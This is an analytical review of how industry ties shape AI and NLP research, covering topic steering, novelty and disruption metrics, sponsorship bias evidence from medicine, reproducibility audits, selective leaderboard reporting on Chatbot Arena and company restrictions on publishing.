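
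The baseline does not affect the finding that 43 of 50 academic papers used a pre-trained model, but it is unclear how much they needed one. Aitken and colleagues define reliance as needing something so much that one could not succeed without it. Seven academic papers got into EMNLP without a pre-trained model, but it is unknown whether the other 43 teams could have done the same with their own research questions. The papers also predate ChatGPT's release, so academics may depend on company models more now.

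Biologists can buy microscopes without letting the manufacturers choose their questions, but the maker of a language model has more influence over research because it decides which languages the model learns and who may use it. According to Abdalla and colleagues, most researchers had no access to GPT-3 for almost a year. OpenAI then let them send it text through an online service that offered only some of its functions. Researchers outside the company could not study questions that required the missing functions.

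### Three explanations

Companies may steer the research agenda by paying for grants and internships and deciding which tools to share, since researchers may turn to the problems that these make easier or more rewarding. The topics of mixed teams and the fields that industry-funded papers cite both fit this explanation. Companies almost certainly steer their own employees, as the link between Salesforce's products and its research suggests. It is harder to establish that they change what academics study, because that requires showing that academics would otherwise have asked different questions. Aitken and colleagues make the same point and state that their survey does not prove corporate capture.

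Differences in resources may explain why industry and academic researchers choose different problems, even if companies don't steer research. Färber and Tampakis point out that companies favour the areas where deep learning has had the most effect, and where computing power and private data help most. An academic with a small budget may sensibly choose theory or analysis. Resources easily best explain who builds the largest models. But they don't explain why companies publish less on what happens after release, even though they have better data on it than anyone else, or why Salesforce and Alphabet, both large technology companies, favour different subjects.

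Researchers may also choose employers who share their interests. According to Färber and Tampakis, Jurowetzki and colleagues found that academics who worked on deep learning were more likely than others to move to industry. Part of the difference in topics therefore existed before companies hired them. But their preferences can't explain the difference in who builds leading models, because an academic who wanted to build one would still need the money.

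These explanations can operate together. For example, a company that donates computing time for work on only one subject is both providing a resource and steering research. It seems likely that resources determine who builds the largest models, commercial interest determines which applications a company studies, and researchers' prior interests explain much of the rest. Nobody has yet measured the size of each effect.

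### What data would tell them apart

The explanations predict different things when someone's circumstances change.

| Evidence | If companies steer | If resources decide | If researchers choose like-minded employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person's topics before and after joining a company | Shift towards the employer's products | Shift towards expensive methods | Little change |
| Academics who win public computing time, compared with applicants who narrowly miss it | Little difference | Winners shift towards expensive methods | Little difference |
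| Academics whose company grant ends because the company closes the programme | Drop the company's subjects | Drop only the expensive work | Little change |

Moves from universities to companies are the easiest to study, because papers list affiliations and dates. Researchers who move need to be compared with academics who had similar interests beforehand but stayed in universities. Suppose that future company employees devote 40% of their papers to large models while still at university, compared with 20% for academics in general. Two years after they move, their share is 60%. By then, the share is 50% among academics who also started at 40% but stayed, and 30% among academics in general.

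The gap between company researchers and academics in general is then 30 percentage points. The similar academics who stayed differ from academics in general by 20 points, so that part of the gap reflects earlier interests. The other 10 points are associated with the move, but the job might not have caused them, since people may change employer because they have already decided to change subject. To divide those 10 points between the employer's steering and its resources, a study would have to check whether the new papers follow the employer's products or just use more computing power.

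Public computing grants offer a clearer test of whether resources affect what researchers work on. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, so if their topics later differ, the computing time is probably the cause. This test would need the scores of unsuccessful applicants, which funders rarely publish. Testing whether companies steer research through funding would need complete lists of company grants, including what each company asked for, and public records of company funding have large gaps.

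Aitken and colleagues propose comparing periods or subfields with more and less industry involvement. This is more practical because the papers are already public, but companies tend to enter subjects that are about to grow. Whatever attracted them to a subfield could also cause it to change direction after they arrive.

Analyses of published papers cannot show which projects a company turned down or kept private. Internal proposals and publication reviews would be useful for studying the gap in research on deployed products, but outsiders rarely see them.

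## Whose papers bring in new ideas?

Purely academic papers tend to score higher on novelty than industry-only papers, but the gap is small and depends on how researchers measure it. Studies disagree about which group's papers do more to replace earlier work. These scores are indirect, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of papers and judge how original each one is.

### Two ways to score a paper

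The disruption index uses later citations to estimate whether a paper has replaced the work it built on. The formula is:

*D* = (*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

Here *A* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *C* is the number that cite only the references. If *A* is 60, *B* is 30 and *C* is 10, the score is (60 − 30) ÷ 100, or 0.3. The score ranges from −1, when every later paper cites both the paper and its references, to 1, when every later paper cites the paper and none of its references.

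*C* can change the score a great deal. If 910 later papers had cited only the references, the same paper would score 0.03. In a busy field, where many papers still cite the older work, most scores will therefore be close to zero. In *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue that the index measures how far a paper displaces its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles, rather than innovation in an absolute sense.

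Atypicality is calculated from a paper's references. For every pair of journals or conferences in the reference list, the method compares how often papers cite the two together with how often they would in a randomly shuffled citation network. This difference, measured in standard deviations, is the pair's z-score. If chance alone would lead 50 papers to cite a robotics conference together with a medical journal, with a standard deviation of 10, and only 20 do, the z-score is −3. The lowest tenth of a paper's z-scores, which come from its most unusual pairs, determines its atypicality, and the median z-score shows how conventional the paper is overall.

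A paper can do well on novelty and badly on disruption, or the reverse. A paper presenting a better image classifier may cite the same computer vision papers as everyone else and then replace them in later reference lists. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025), an analysis of 41 million research articles, found that more atypical papers tended to be less disruptive, whether they had few citations or many. Academia could therefore lead on novelty while industry leads on disruption.

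### Novelty by reference list

Liang and colleagues scored the atypicality of 204,786 AI conference papers. They reversed the sign of the score, so that a higher number means a more unusual paper, and fitted the same kind of model as for citations, adding controls in steps. The table gives the offset for each type of team.

| What the model allows for | Academic | Mixed | Industry-only |
|---|---|---|---|
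| Team type only | 10.5 | 5.1 | −15.6 |
| Also team size | 11.8 | 2.4 | −14.2 |
| Also authors' academic age and h-index | 12.4 | 1.2 | −13.6 |
| Also field | 9.5 | 2.0 | −11.5 |

The text of Liang and colleagues' preprint disagrees with the first row of the table. According to the text, mixed teams are the most novel until the model accounts for team size, after which academic teams overtake them. In the table, academic teams lead from the start. The latest version, revised in September 2024, contains this discrepancy. Either way, industry-only teams come last and academic teams lead in the final model.

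It does matter for their conclusion about collaboration. They write that mixed teams behave much like industry teams, but in the final model mixed teams are 7.5 points below academic teams and 13.4 above industry-only ones, which puts them closer to academia on this measure.

The academic lead over industry-only teams falls from 26 points to 21 after all the controls. Robotics papers score 46 points above NLP papers, a gap more than twice as large. Individual papers vary far more than either gap. The fit statistic that Liang and colleagues report implies a standard deviation of about 260 points around the model's predictions, so the academic lead is roughly 8% of one standard deviation. A few extreme scores probably inflate the standard deviation, so the typical gap may be more noticeable than this percentage implies.

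They also report that the median academic paper in 2020 was 2.8 times as atypical as the median industry paper. This ratio is hard to interpret because atypicality scores can be negative, and the t-test they cite in support compares means, not medians.

### Novelty by content

*Exploring the Relationship Between Team Institutional Composition and Novelty in Academic Papers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures novelty from a paper's text rather than its reference list, which shows only indirectly what the paper combines. (This is not the Chen team that studied borderline ICLR papers.) The researchers trained software to find the methods, data sets, tools and evaluation metrics named in 14,812 papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. A language model turned each term into a list of numbers, so that terms with similar meanings lie close together. The researchers labelled the most distant tenth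 of all pairs of terms as unusual, and a paper's novelty score is the share of its pairs that are unusual. A paper with 10 terms has 45 pairs, so if nine of them are unusual it scores 0.2.

About 5% of industry-only papers reached the top tenth for novelty, compared with 10% of academic papers and 11% of mixed ones. With controls for topic, year, team size, international collaboration and prestigious institutions, academic papers still led industry-only papers by 3.9 percentage points, and mixed papers led them by 4.4. Chen and colleagues rank mixed teams first, but their half-point lead over academic teams is well within the margin of error.

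Two members of the same research group then got a weaker result from much the same papers. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) covered the same three conferences from 2000 to 2022. After controls, it found no significant difference in average novelty between academic and industry-only papers (p = 0.17). Academic papers had 23% higher odds of reaching the top tenth, but that was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), and mixed papers did not differ significantly from industry-only ones.

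One likely reason for the difference is that only Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the number of terms in each paper. A paper with five terms has 10 pairs, so a single odd pair adds 0.1 to its score. A paper with 35 terms has 595 pairs, so its score will rarely be extreme. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with more terms were much less likely to reach the top tenth. If industry papers name more tools and data sets, part of the academic lead that Chen and colleagues found would come from how the score is calculated.

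In the data from Zhao and colleagues, industry papers made more distant combinations involving data sets, which fits companies' access to private data, while academic papers made more distant combinations of tools and metrics. The two sectors hardly differed in their combinations of methods with other methods. Academic patents scored higher than company patents, but only 470 of the 25,305 patents came from universities alone, and universities probably patent only selected work.

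A weakness of both studies is that the distance between two terms is fixed, so an odd pairing counts as unusual the hundredth time someone uses it as well as the first. The score measures how different a paper's terms are from each other, but is little help in identifying who combined them first.

### Two opposite results on disruption

Liang and colleagues found that the average disruption score of industry papers was 42% higher than that of academic papers. They give a p-value below 0.001, but their t statistic (2.75) corresponds to about 0.006, which is still significant. Their models with controls cover citations and atypicality but not disruption, so this is a raw comparison. They also don't report the two averages. If those are near zero, as the formula suggests, 42% could be a difference of a few thousandths.

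Chow and Poon found the opposite in 2026. They calculated a five-year disruption index for the 399,881 papers in their citation analysis and ranked the papers by it within each publication year. The adjusted chance of reaching the top tenth was 10.3% for academic papers and 7.8% for both mixed and industry-only papers.

Both results can be right, because an average depends on how high the top scores are, while a place in the top tenth depends only on passing a cutoff. The invented figures below produce both findings.

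| Out of 1,000 papers | Academic | Industry-only |
|---|---|---|
| Papers scoring 0.55 | 0 | 10 |
| Papers scoring 0.07 | 103 | 68 |
| Papers scoring 0 | 897 | 922 |
| Average score | 0.0072 | 0.0103 |
| Share above a cutoff of 0.05 | 10.3% | 7.8% |

In this example, ten exceptional papers raise industry's average score to 42% above academia's, even though an academic paper is more likely to pass the cutoff. Real scores are less tidy, but industry citations are similarly concentrated in a few papers.

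The years covered could also matter. Liang and colleagues saw disruption rise sharply for all types of team after 2010, the same period in which company papers multiplied. If their comparison pools all years, industry papers would look more disruptive partly because more of them are recent. Ranking within each year, as Chow and Poon did, removes that advantage. (Not all of their 2021 papers had a full five years of citations, however.)

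The choice of papers also affects the scores. Liang and colleagues used conference papers, while Chow and Poon included journal articles and preprints that few people read. The formula can give little-read papers very high scores. Suppose two later papers cite an obscure article and ignore its references, and three others cite only the references. The article scores 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. Now suppose a famous paper has 10,000 citations, 4,000 of them from papers that also cite its references, and another 20,000 papers cite only the references. The famous paper scores about 0.07.

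Missing data make this worse. If a database has no reference list for a paper, *B* and *C* are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Chow and Poon do not explain how they treated such papers. If obscure articles with patchy records come mostly from universities, they would raise the academic share of the top tenth even if they were not disruptive.

*Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research* describes a companion project in which Lau and Lau examined 16,202 papers from CVPR, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. They found a small set with few citations and very high disruption scores, and suggest that this work will shape the field before it is widely recognised. Some of it may, but the formula would produce such a set even if none of it did.

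Chow and Poon's result is the better guide to a typical paper because it adjusts for other features and does not depend on a few extreme scores. But the adjustments may not have included team size. Zhao and colleagues summarise earlier research on science in general that links small teams with disruption, so a model without team size would partly compare small teams with large ones.

### Who leads, and who moves

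Among the mixed papers Liang and colleagues studied, those whose first and last authors both worked for companies were the most disruptive. Novelty depended more on the last author. The most atypical mixed papers had a first author from industry and a last author from academia, followed by those with academics in both positions, though Liang and colleagues' discussion section reverses these two. Senior academics may bring wider reading to a joint project, or companies may choose academic leaders for projects that cross fields.

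Another approach is to follow researchers who change sector. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved from universities to companies. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the literature, reports that the study covers 143,000 researchers and 1.7 million papers, and that the decline in novelty, disruption and citations grows with time in industry.

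This agrees with the academic lead on novelty, and it is stronger evidence than a comparison of different people. It could still mislead. Someone hired soon after her best paper will probably do less striking work next, wherever she is. A company may also keep her most original work private, which would make her published papers less novel even if her ideas were not.

### Tracing ideas through citations

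None of these scores tracks individual ideas from one paper to the next. In *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023) tried to do that for 166,455 AI papers published up to 2020. They treated phrases in abstracts, such as "fairness" or "deep learning", as "memes", units of culture that people copy from one another.

They first scored each paper from 0 to 1 by the share of its affiliations that belonged to 17 Big Tech companies. Almost 98% of papers scored 0 and about 0.5% scored 1. Dividing the papers in between more finely added nothing, so they used academic, mixed and Big Tech groups. The academic group also includes government and non-profit institutions.

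For each phrase, they then calculated a "sticking factor", the share of papers that use the phrase among those citing an earlier paper that contains it. If 200 papers cite Big Tech papers that mention "transfer learning" and 80 of them also mention it, the sticking factor for Big Tech is 0.4. If 1,000 papers cite academic papers that mention it and 300 of them also mention it, the academic factor is 0.3. By this measure, the phrase would spread more easily from Big Tech papers.

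Across all phrases, the factors for academia and Big Tech did not differ significantly. But when Giziński and colleagues compared the same phrases across groups, Big Tech had the highest factors, followed by companies in general and then academia. They conclude that the usual picture of Big Tech dominance is too simple. The first comparison supports this conclusion, since academics spread many ideas that Big Tech papers never mention. The second suggests that when both groups discuss an idea, readers are more likely to take it up from a Big Tech paper.

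Differences in group size may partly explain that second result. The team left out phrases with a factor of zero in the first comparison, and if it did the same in the second, it favoured the smallest group. When only two papers cite a Big Tech paper with a given phrase, the factor can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so leaving out the zeros makes 0.5 the lowest possible value. An academic phrase with 1,000 citing papers can score 0.01 and stay in the comparison. The collection had about 200 academic papers for every purely Big Tech paper, so this could matter a lot.

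The method also cannot establish where a researcher found an idea. A paper that cites both a Google paper and a university paper on transfer learning counts towards both factors. A high factor shows that people repeat a phrase after reading one group's papers, even if another group used it first.

### What citations cannot show about originality

*SC4ANM* (2025), a study of automated novelty prediction, defines a novel paper as one that presents new knowledge, such as a new question, method or result. Citation patterns instead show how authors connect papers. Suppose a university group proposes a method and a company later publishes a larger, better-engineered version with free software. Researchers cite the company's paper because they used that version. The company's paper then scores as disruptive, although the idea came from the university.

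Authors can also affect their own disruption scores. If the company's paper doesn't cite the university paper, later papers that cite both will count towards *A* instead of *B*, which raises the company paper's score.

Atypicality has the opposite weakness. A new proof about neural networks may look conventional because it cites only the usual ML conferences, while a routine application of a standard model to chest X-rays may look novel because it cites medical journals. Zhao and colleagues argue for analysing text instead, partly because atypicality can confuse novelty with work that crosses disciplines. But they acknowledge that nobody has checked their own measure against expert judgments of originality.

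## Do industry ties bias what papers report?

In medicine, studies that a company sponsors favour its product more often than independent studies do. No large audit has tested whether the same is true of ML or NLP papers. Researchers have compared how well industry and academic authors document their experiments and how openly they admit weaknesses, and found small differences. The more worrying evidence concerns results that companies withhold, and much of it comes from employees talking to journalists.

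### The evidence from medicine

The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an international organisation that summarises medical evidence. The team collected 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Two people screened each paper and extracted its data, and the team then pooled the comparisons.

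Their main measure is the risk ratio, which is the share of sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature.

| Feature of the study | Papers pooled | Risk ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
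| Conclusions agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if half of the independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones did. The fourth row suggests that sponsored studies were also more likely to draw conclusions their own results did not support. Too few papers cover harms to say anything about them. Lundh and colleagues rate the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

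Poorly run trials don't explain the gap. Sponsored studies were as good as the others at assigning patients at random and following them up, and better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment). Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship causes a bias that the standard quality checks miss. Those checks look at how a trial was run, and are less useful for judging whether the company compared its drug with a weak rival, or with a strong rival at too low a dose. Another possible explanation is that companies may pay for large trials only when early results look good, in which case their drugs would succeed more often even without bias.

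Newer figures are consistent with this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials* (Siena et al., 2023) examined 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those that also had other funders. The reported odds ratio of 2.9 can't be compared directly with Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.27. As a risk ratio, 92% against 80% is only 1.15. The comparison also leaves out trials with no industry funding.

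### Why the method is hard to copy

According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these comparisons are possible because most medical trial reports declare their funding, so an analyst can divide them cleanly into two groups. Trials of the same kind of treatment are also often similar enough to combine.

It is hard to compare ML papers with and without company ties because many ties go undeclared, so the "independent" group would include papers with hidden ties. The papers also rarely address the same question. Two trials of a blood pressure drug may both measure blood pressure after a year, but two papers on machine translation may use different languages, data sets, rival systems and scoring methods.

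An even bigger difficulty is that an ML paper typically introduces its authors' own system and reports that it beats older ones. Academics have as much reason as company staff to want that result. Suppose 95% of academic papers report that the new system won. Even if 100% of industry papers did, the risk ratio would be only 1.05, and it would not reveal a serious bias shared by both groups.

A fairer test would use papers that evaluate an existing commercial product, such as a language model, and compare the scores its maker reports with those outsiders get on the same benchmarks. Even then, both would need to use the same version of the model and the same instructions, because a difference in either can change the score. A company can also tune its own model more carefully than a rival's, much as a drug company can choose the dose of a rival's drug in a trial.

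### Code, data and documentation

Researchers have been able to check whether industry papers give readers what they need to repeat the work. Coakley and colleagues looked for seven items in each empirical paper:

- a link to the code
- data that anyone can use
- how the authors divided the data between training and testing
- pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm in near-ordinary language
- the hardware
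- the software, with version numbers
- the settings of the experiment

For each of seven items, Coakley and colleagues compared the share of industry-affiliated papers that included it with the share of purely academic papers that did, separately for each of five conferences and 11 years. That made 378 comparisons rather than 385 because IJCAI did not meet in 2014. Industry papers had the higher share in 200, academic papers in 177, and one was a tie. A fair coin tossed 377 times would land heads at least 200 times about one time in eight, so they conclude that the result is consistent with chance.

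Academic papers led in most comparisons from 2014 to 2017, and industry papers have led in most since 2018, a change the total doesn't show. The first four years include only 133 comparisons. If academic papers led in more than half of those, industry papers must have led in at least 55% of the remaining 245 to reach their total of 200. The early results also agree with two older studies that Coakley and colleagues cite, which found that industry authors shared less code.

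Counting wins gives a lead of half a percentage point the same weight as a lead of twenty points. A company's wish for secrecy should matter most in industry-only papers, but the audit groups these with papers that also have university co-authors, who may be the ones releasing the code.

Coakley and colleagues suspect that companies send conferences mainly work they are happy to share, which could be one reason industry papers have improved. Houssard offers a different reason, that academics tend to treat code as a means to a publication, while company researchers gain credit, and their employers money, from the code itself. If the first explanation is right, the improvement comes partly from companies holding back other work, and an audit of published papers would make companies look more open as they became more selective.

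Sharing code makes errors easier to find. The best evidence for its value is a small replication study by Gundersen and colleagues, which reproduced six of seven papers that shared both code and data, but only five of fifteen that shared data alone. Sharing code doesn't make a result unbiased, though, because even a paper that anyone can reproduce may report only the tests on which its system did well.

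### What authors admit about their own work

Since late 2022, the main NLP conferences have required a section on limitations, an obvious place where company authors could say less than academics would. Thaeprasit and colleagues used a language model to label the kinds of limitation these sections describe, and it agreed with human labelers about as well as they agreed with one another. They compared papers whose authors all worked for large companies with papers that had no large-company authors, leaving out mixed papers.

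The clearest difference was in scope limitations, where authors say they tested only certain models, languages or data sets. These appeared in 56.6% of the large-company papers and 63.6% of the others (adjusted p = 0.019). Large-company papers mentioned a shortage of data less often (9.8% against 13.4%) and were somewhat more likely to report that a method was slow or performed poorly, but these differences were not statistically significant.

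The seven-point gap could mean that company authors are less candid, but it could equally mean that they have fewer limitations to report. A laboratory with more computing power can test more models, and a company with more data runs short less often. The fastest-growing scope limitation was the size of the models tested, where companies have the advantage. Thaeprasit and colleagues did not adjust this comparison for topic or year, either of which could also produce a gap. They note that their data record only the limitations authors reported, which may differ from the actual ones.

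Candour is hard to measure by counting topics anyway. In the same data, authors often softened an admission by following it with plans for future work, and 90 papers from 2025 had a limitations section that admitted no limitation at all. Thaeprasit and colleagues did not report whether company authors did this more. (Three of the six worked at Google Research and the team used Google's models for the labelling, so they had an interest in the comparison, though the main result does not flatter large companies.)

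### Questions that go unasked

A field can mislead even if every paper in it is accurate, because researchers may study some questions heavily and neglect others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a possible example in the 295 papers on social media they examined, which they sorted into five subjects by shared references. Industry ties were about as common as expected in work on mental health, social networks and political behaviour. They were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation, and rare in work on platform dynamics, which includes how network structure affects what spreads.

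The misinformation papers often described experiments in which people decide whether to share false headlines. These experiments draw attention to users' choices, whereas work on platform dynamics is more likely to find fault with the product. The misinformation papers were each cited about half as often, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two groups had similar citation totals.

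This is what we would expect if companies preferred to fund research on their users. But the smallest of the five groups had only 31 papers, and the team cannot tell whether companies changed researchers' priorities or supported researchers whose priorities already suited them. The team also did not test whether papers with ties reached different findings from papers without ties on the same question, which is what the Cochrane review measured.

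A preference can spread among researchers without any instruction from a company. In 90 interviews, Berman and colleagues found that university AI researchers had absorbed companies' commercial logic and preferred general, scalable results that work across many applications and places. A researcher with this outlook might pass over a problem that matters to one hospital or one language community, and regard the decision as purely scientific.

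The interviews are good evidence of how researchers see their situation, but not of what they would have done without industry. Academics may like general results even without industry, since general methods also attract more citations. Berman and colleagues chose interviewees from university AI networks, which connect companies, governments and universities, so academics with little industry contact may think differently.

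### Choosing which score to publish

The best-documented case of selective reporting concerns a public ranking of language models. On Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. If one model's score is *d* points higher than another's, its expected chance of winning a vote between them is:

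1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. They collected about 5,800 votes between January and March 2025 and identified who had made the models partly from the models' own replies about their identity. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

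Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because each score depends on a limited number of votes and some will be higher by luck. When Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average, a lead that would normally mean winning 53% of votes.

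In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, disputes the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated gains of up to about 100 points, but LMArena points out that the simulation depends on an assumption about how much the versions differ in quality. (The preprint is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.) LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote on the released model.

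LMArena has the better argument about the size of the effect. Much of the simulated gain comes from choosing a version that users do prefer, which isn't misleading if the company then releases that version. But the smaller effect still matters because the models' scores are so close. The two identical copies were only 17 points apart, yet four other models ranked between them. An extra 11 points could move a model up a couple of places, and a new model gets most of its publicity in its first days, before the fresh votes arrive.

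LMArena also rejects the charge of favouritism. It says that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere, the company behind the critical paper, test nine unreleased models in 2025. It does not deny that the scores of unreleased models stay private. It promised that when a developer has tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes come in.

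The critics also have industry ties. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, which sells language models and competes with Meta and Google, and another worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that also had models in the ranking. They say they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few votes. The paper's conclusions suit Cohere, and several of its recommendations, such as showing all models more evenly, would help the company. But the number of private versions doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and the authors disclosed their submissions. The abstract of the NeurIPS version replaces Meta's name with "one provider".

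The study can't establish whether companies report more selectively than universities. Academic groups also try many versions of a system and publish the best, but few could do so on this site.

### When the employer decides

A company can also stop a paper from appearing. The best-known dispute began in 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others. The paper warned about the environmental cost of large language models and the biases they absorb from their training text. Google's managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff. Gebru said Google then fired her for objecting.

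Google gave a different account. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff that the authors had sent the paper to the conference without waiting for internal review, which normally took two weeks. He wrote that the paper fell short of Google's standard because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google declined to meet them and accepted her resignation. Some of her colleagues disputed that Google normally enforced the two-week rule.

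The two sides agree that managers judged the paper unfit to publish and that their objections concerned its scholarship, not trade secrets. Conference reviewers normally assess scholarship, and FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper. Bosten and Kleinberg mention the dispute as an example of companies abandoning critical research. The example is unusual because the paper was still published, in 2021, and became one of the best known in the field. It appeared without Google's name, so a search of affiliations would count it as a paper with no company author.

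Since then, several company laboratories have reportedly tightened their rules. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting to protect its competitive position, which The Next Web (2025) attributes to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked or delayed papers that gave away secrets about Gemini, Google's main model. Papers on generative AI that DeepMind considered strategic could be delayed for six months, according to *Shifting Tides*, a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us. It also includes DeepMind's reply that the new process helps researchers by making things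 clear early on.

All four accounts rest on the same newspaper report, so they do not confirm one another. If the report is right, holding back unflattering comparisons is the kind of selection that the Cochrane review could not rule out in medicine. Holding back findings about OpenAI's weaknesses is harder to explain as self-promotion. Whatever the reason, readers would lose evidence about both companies' models.

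Meta's research group FAIR had to go through additional steps before publishing, as Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* cites six people familiar with the matter, and some employees said the review limited their scientific freedom. In June 2026, The Information reported that leading AI companies were generally publishing less. This is compatible with the steady share of company preprints described earlier, because a few leading laboratories could publish much less while thousands of other company researchers kept publishing as before.

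*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes DeepMind employees in London objecting to legally binding limits on what they can say in public. The clauses restrict criticism for life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new staff, but the researchers want it to change the old contracts too. Even a clause that Google never enforces could discourage someone from describing a paper that was never published.

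Outside experts could make up for some of this, but companies have also tried to control what those experts publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over outside evaluators' publications because they feared losing trade secrets. Only weeks earlier, both companies had promised to let reviewers work freely (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Two people familiar with the talks said that both companies still wanted strict control on October 5, though one of them said that Anthropic's talks with some reviewers had moved on by October 8.

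Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, but reviewers can say when it has made large cuts, which helps readers allow for what is missing.

Companies have good reasons to protect secrets, and sometimes to delay a paper that describes a security flaw. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company stopped a paper for one of these reasons or because the results were embarrassing.

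### Which biases have been tested

The table sets the kinds of bias discussed here beside the evidence for each.

| Possible bias | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Industry papers share less code, data and detail | Coakley and colleagues, five AI conferences | No overall difference, industry ahead since 2018 |
| Company authors admit fewer limitations | Thaeprasit and colleagues, ACL and EMNLP | Fewer scope limitations, for unclear reasons |
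| Ties steer research away from awkward questions | Bak-Coleman and colleagues, social media research | Subjects differ, cause unknown |
| Developers publish only their best scores | Singh and colleagues, one ranking | It happened, but the size of the effect is in dispute |
| Results favour the company's product | Medicine only | No large test in ML or NLP |
| Conclusions go further than the results | Medicine only | No large test in ML or NLP |
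| Employers block unwelcome papers | Disputes and press reports | No count exists |

The biases that remain untested in machine learning and NLP are the ones for which medicine has the strongest evidence. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the full texts in their collection of NLP papers could help show whether industry authors present their findings differently. For example, a company might gain credibility by expressing more certainty than its results justify.

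Published papers alone cannot show a bias in what gets published. Suppose a company compares its model with a rival's in 20 internal studies, and its model wins ten and loses ten. The company publishes all ten wins and four of the losses. Readers then see its model win 10 of 14 comparisons, or 71%, although the two models are equally good. Each paper could be honest, well documented and easy to reproduce. An audit of all 14 would find nothing wrong, because the evidence of bias is in the six unpublished losses.

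Academics also leave disappointing results unpublished, but each group usually decides for itself, and another group is free to publish what the first left out. A company can decide for hundreds of researchers at once, sometimes about a model that outsiders cannot study, and the researchers' contracts may stop them from talking about it. In medicine, public registers let outsiders spot some trials that a sponsor began and never reported, but ML has no general register of experiments. The private versions on Chatbot Arena came to light only because the company had to show them to the public to test them.
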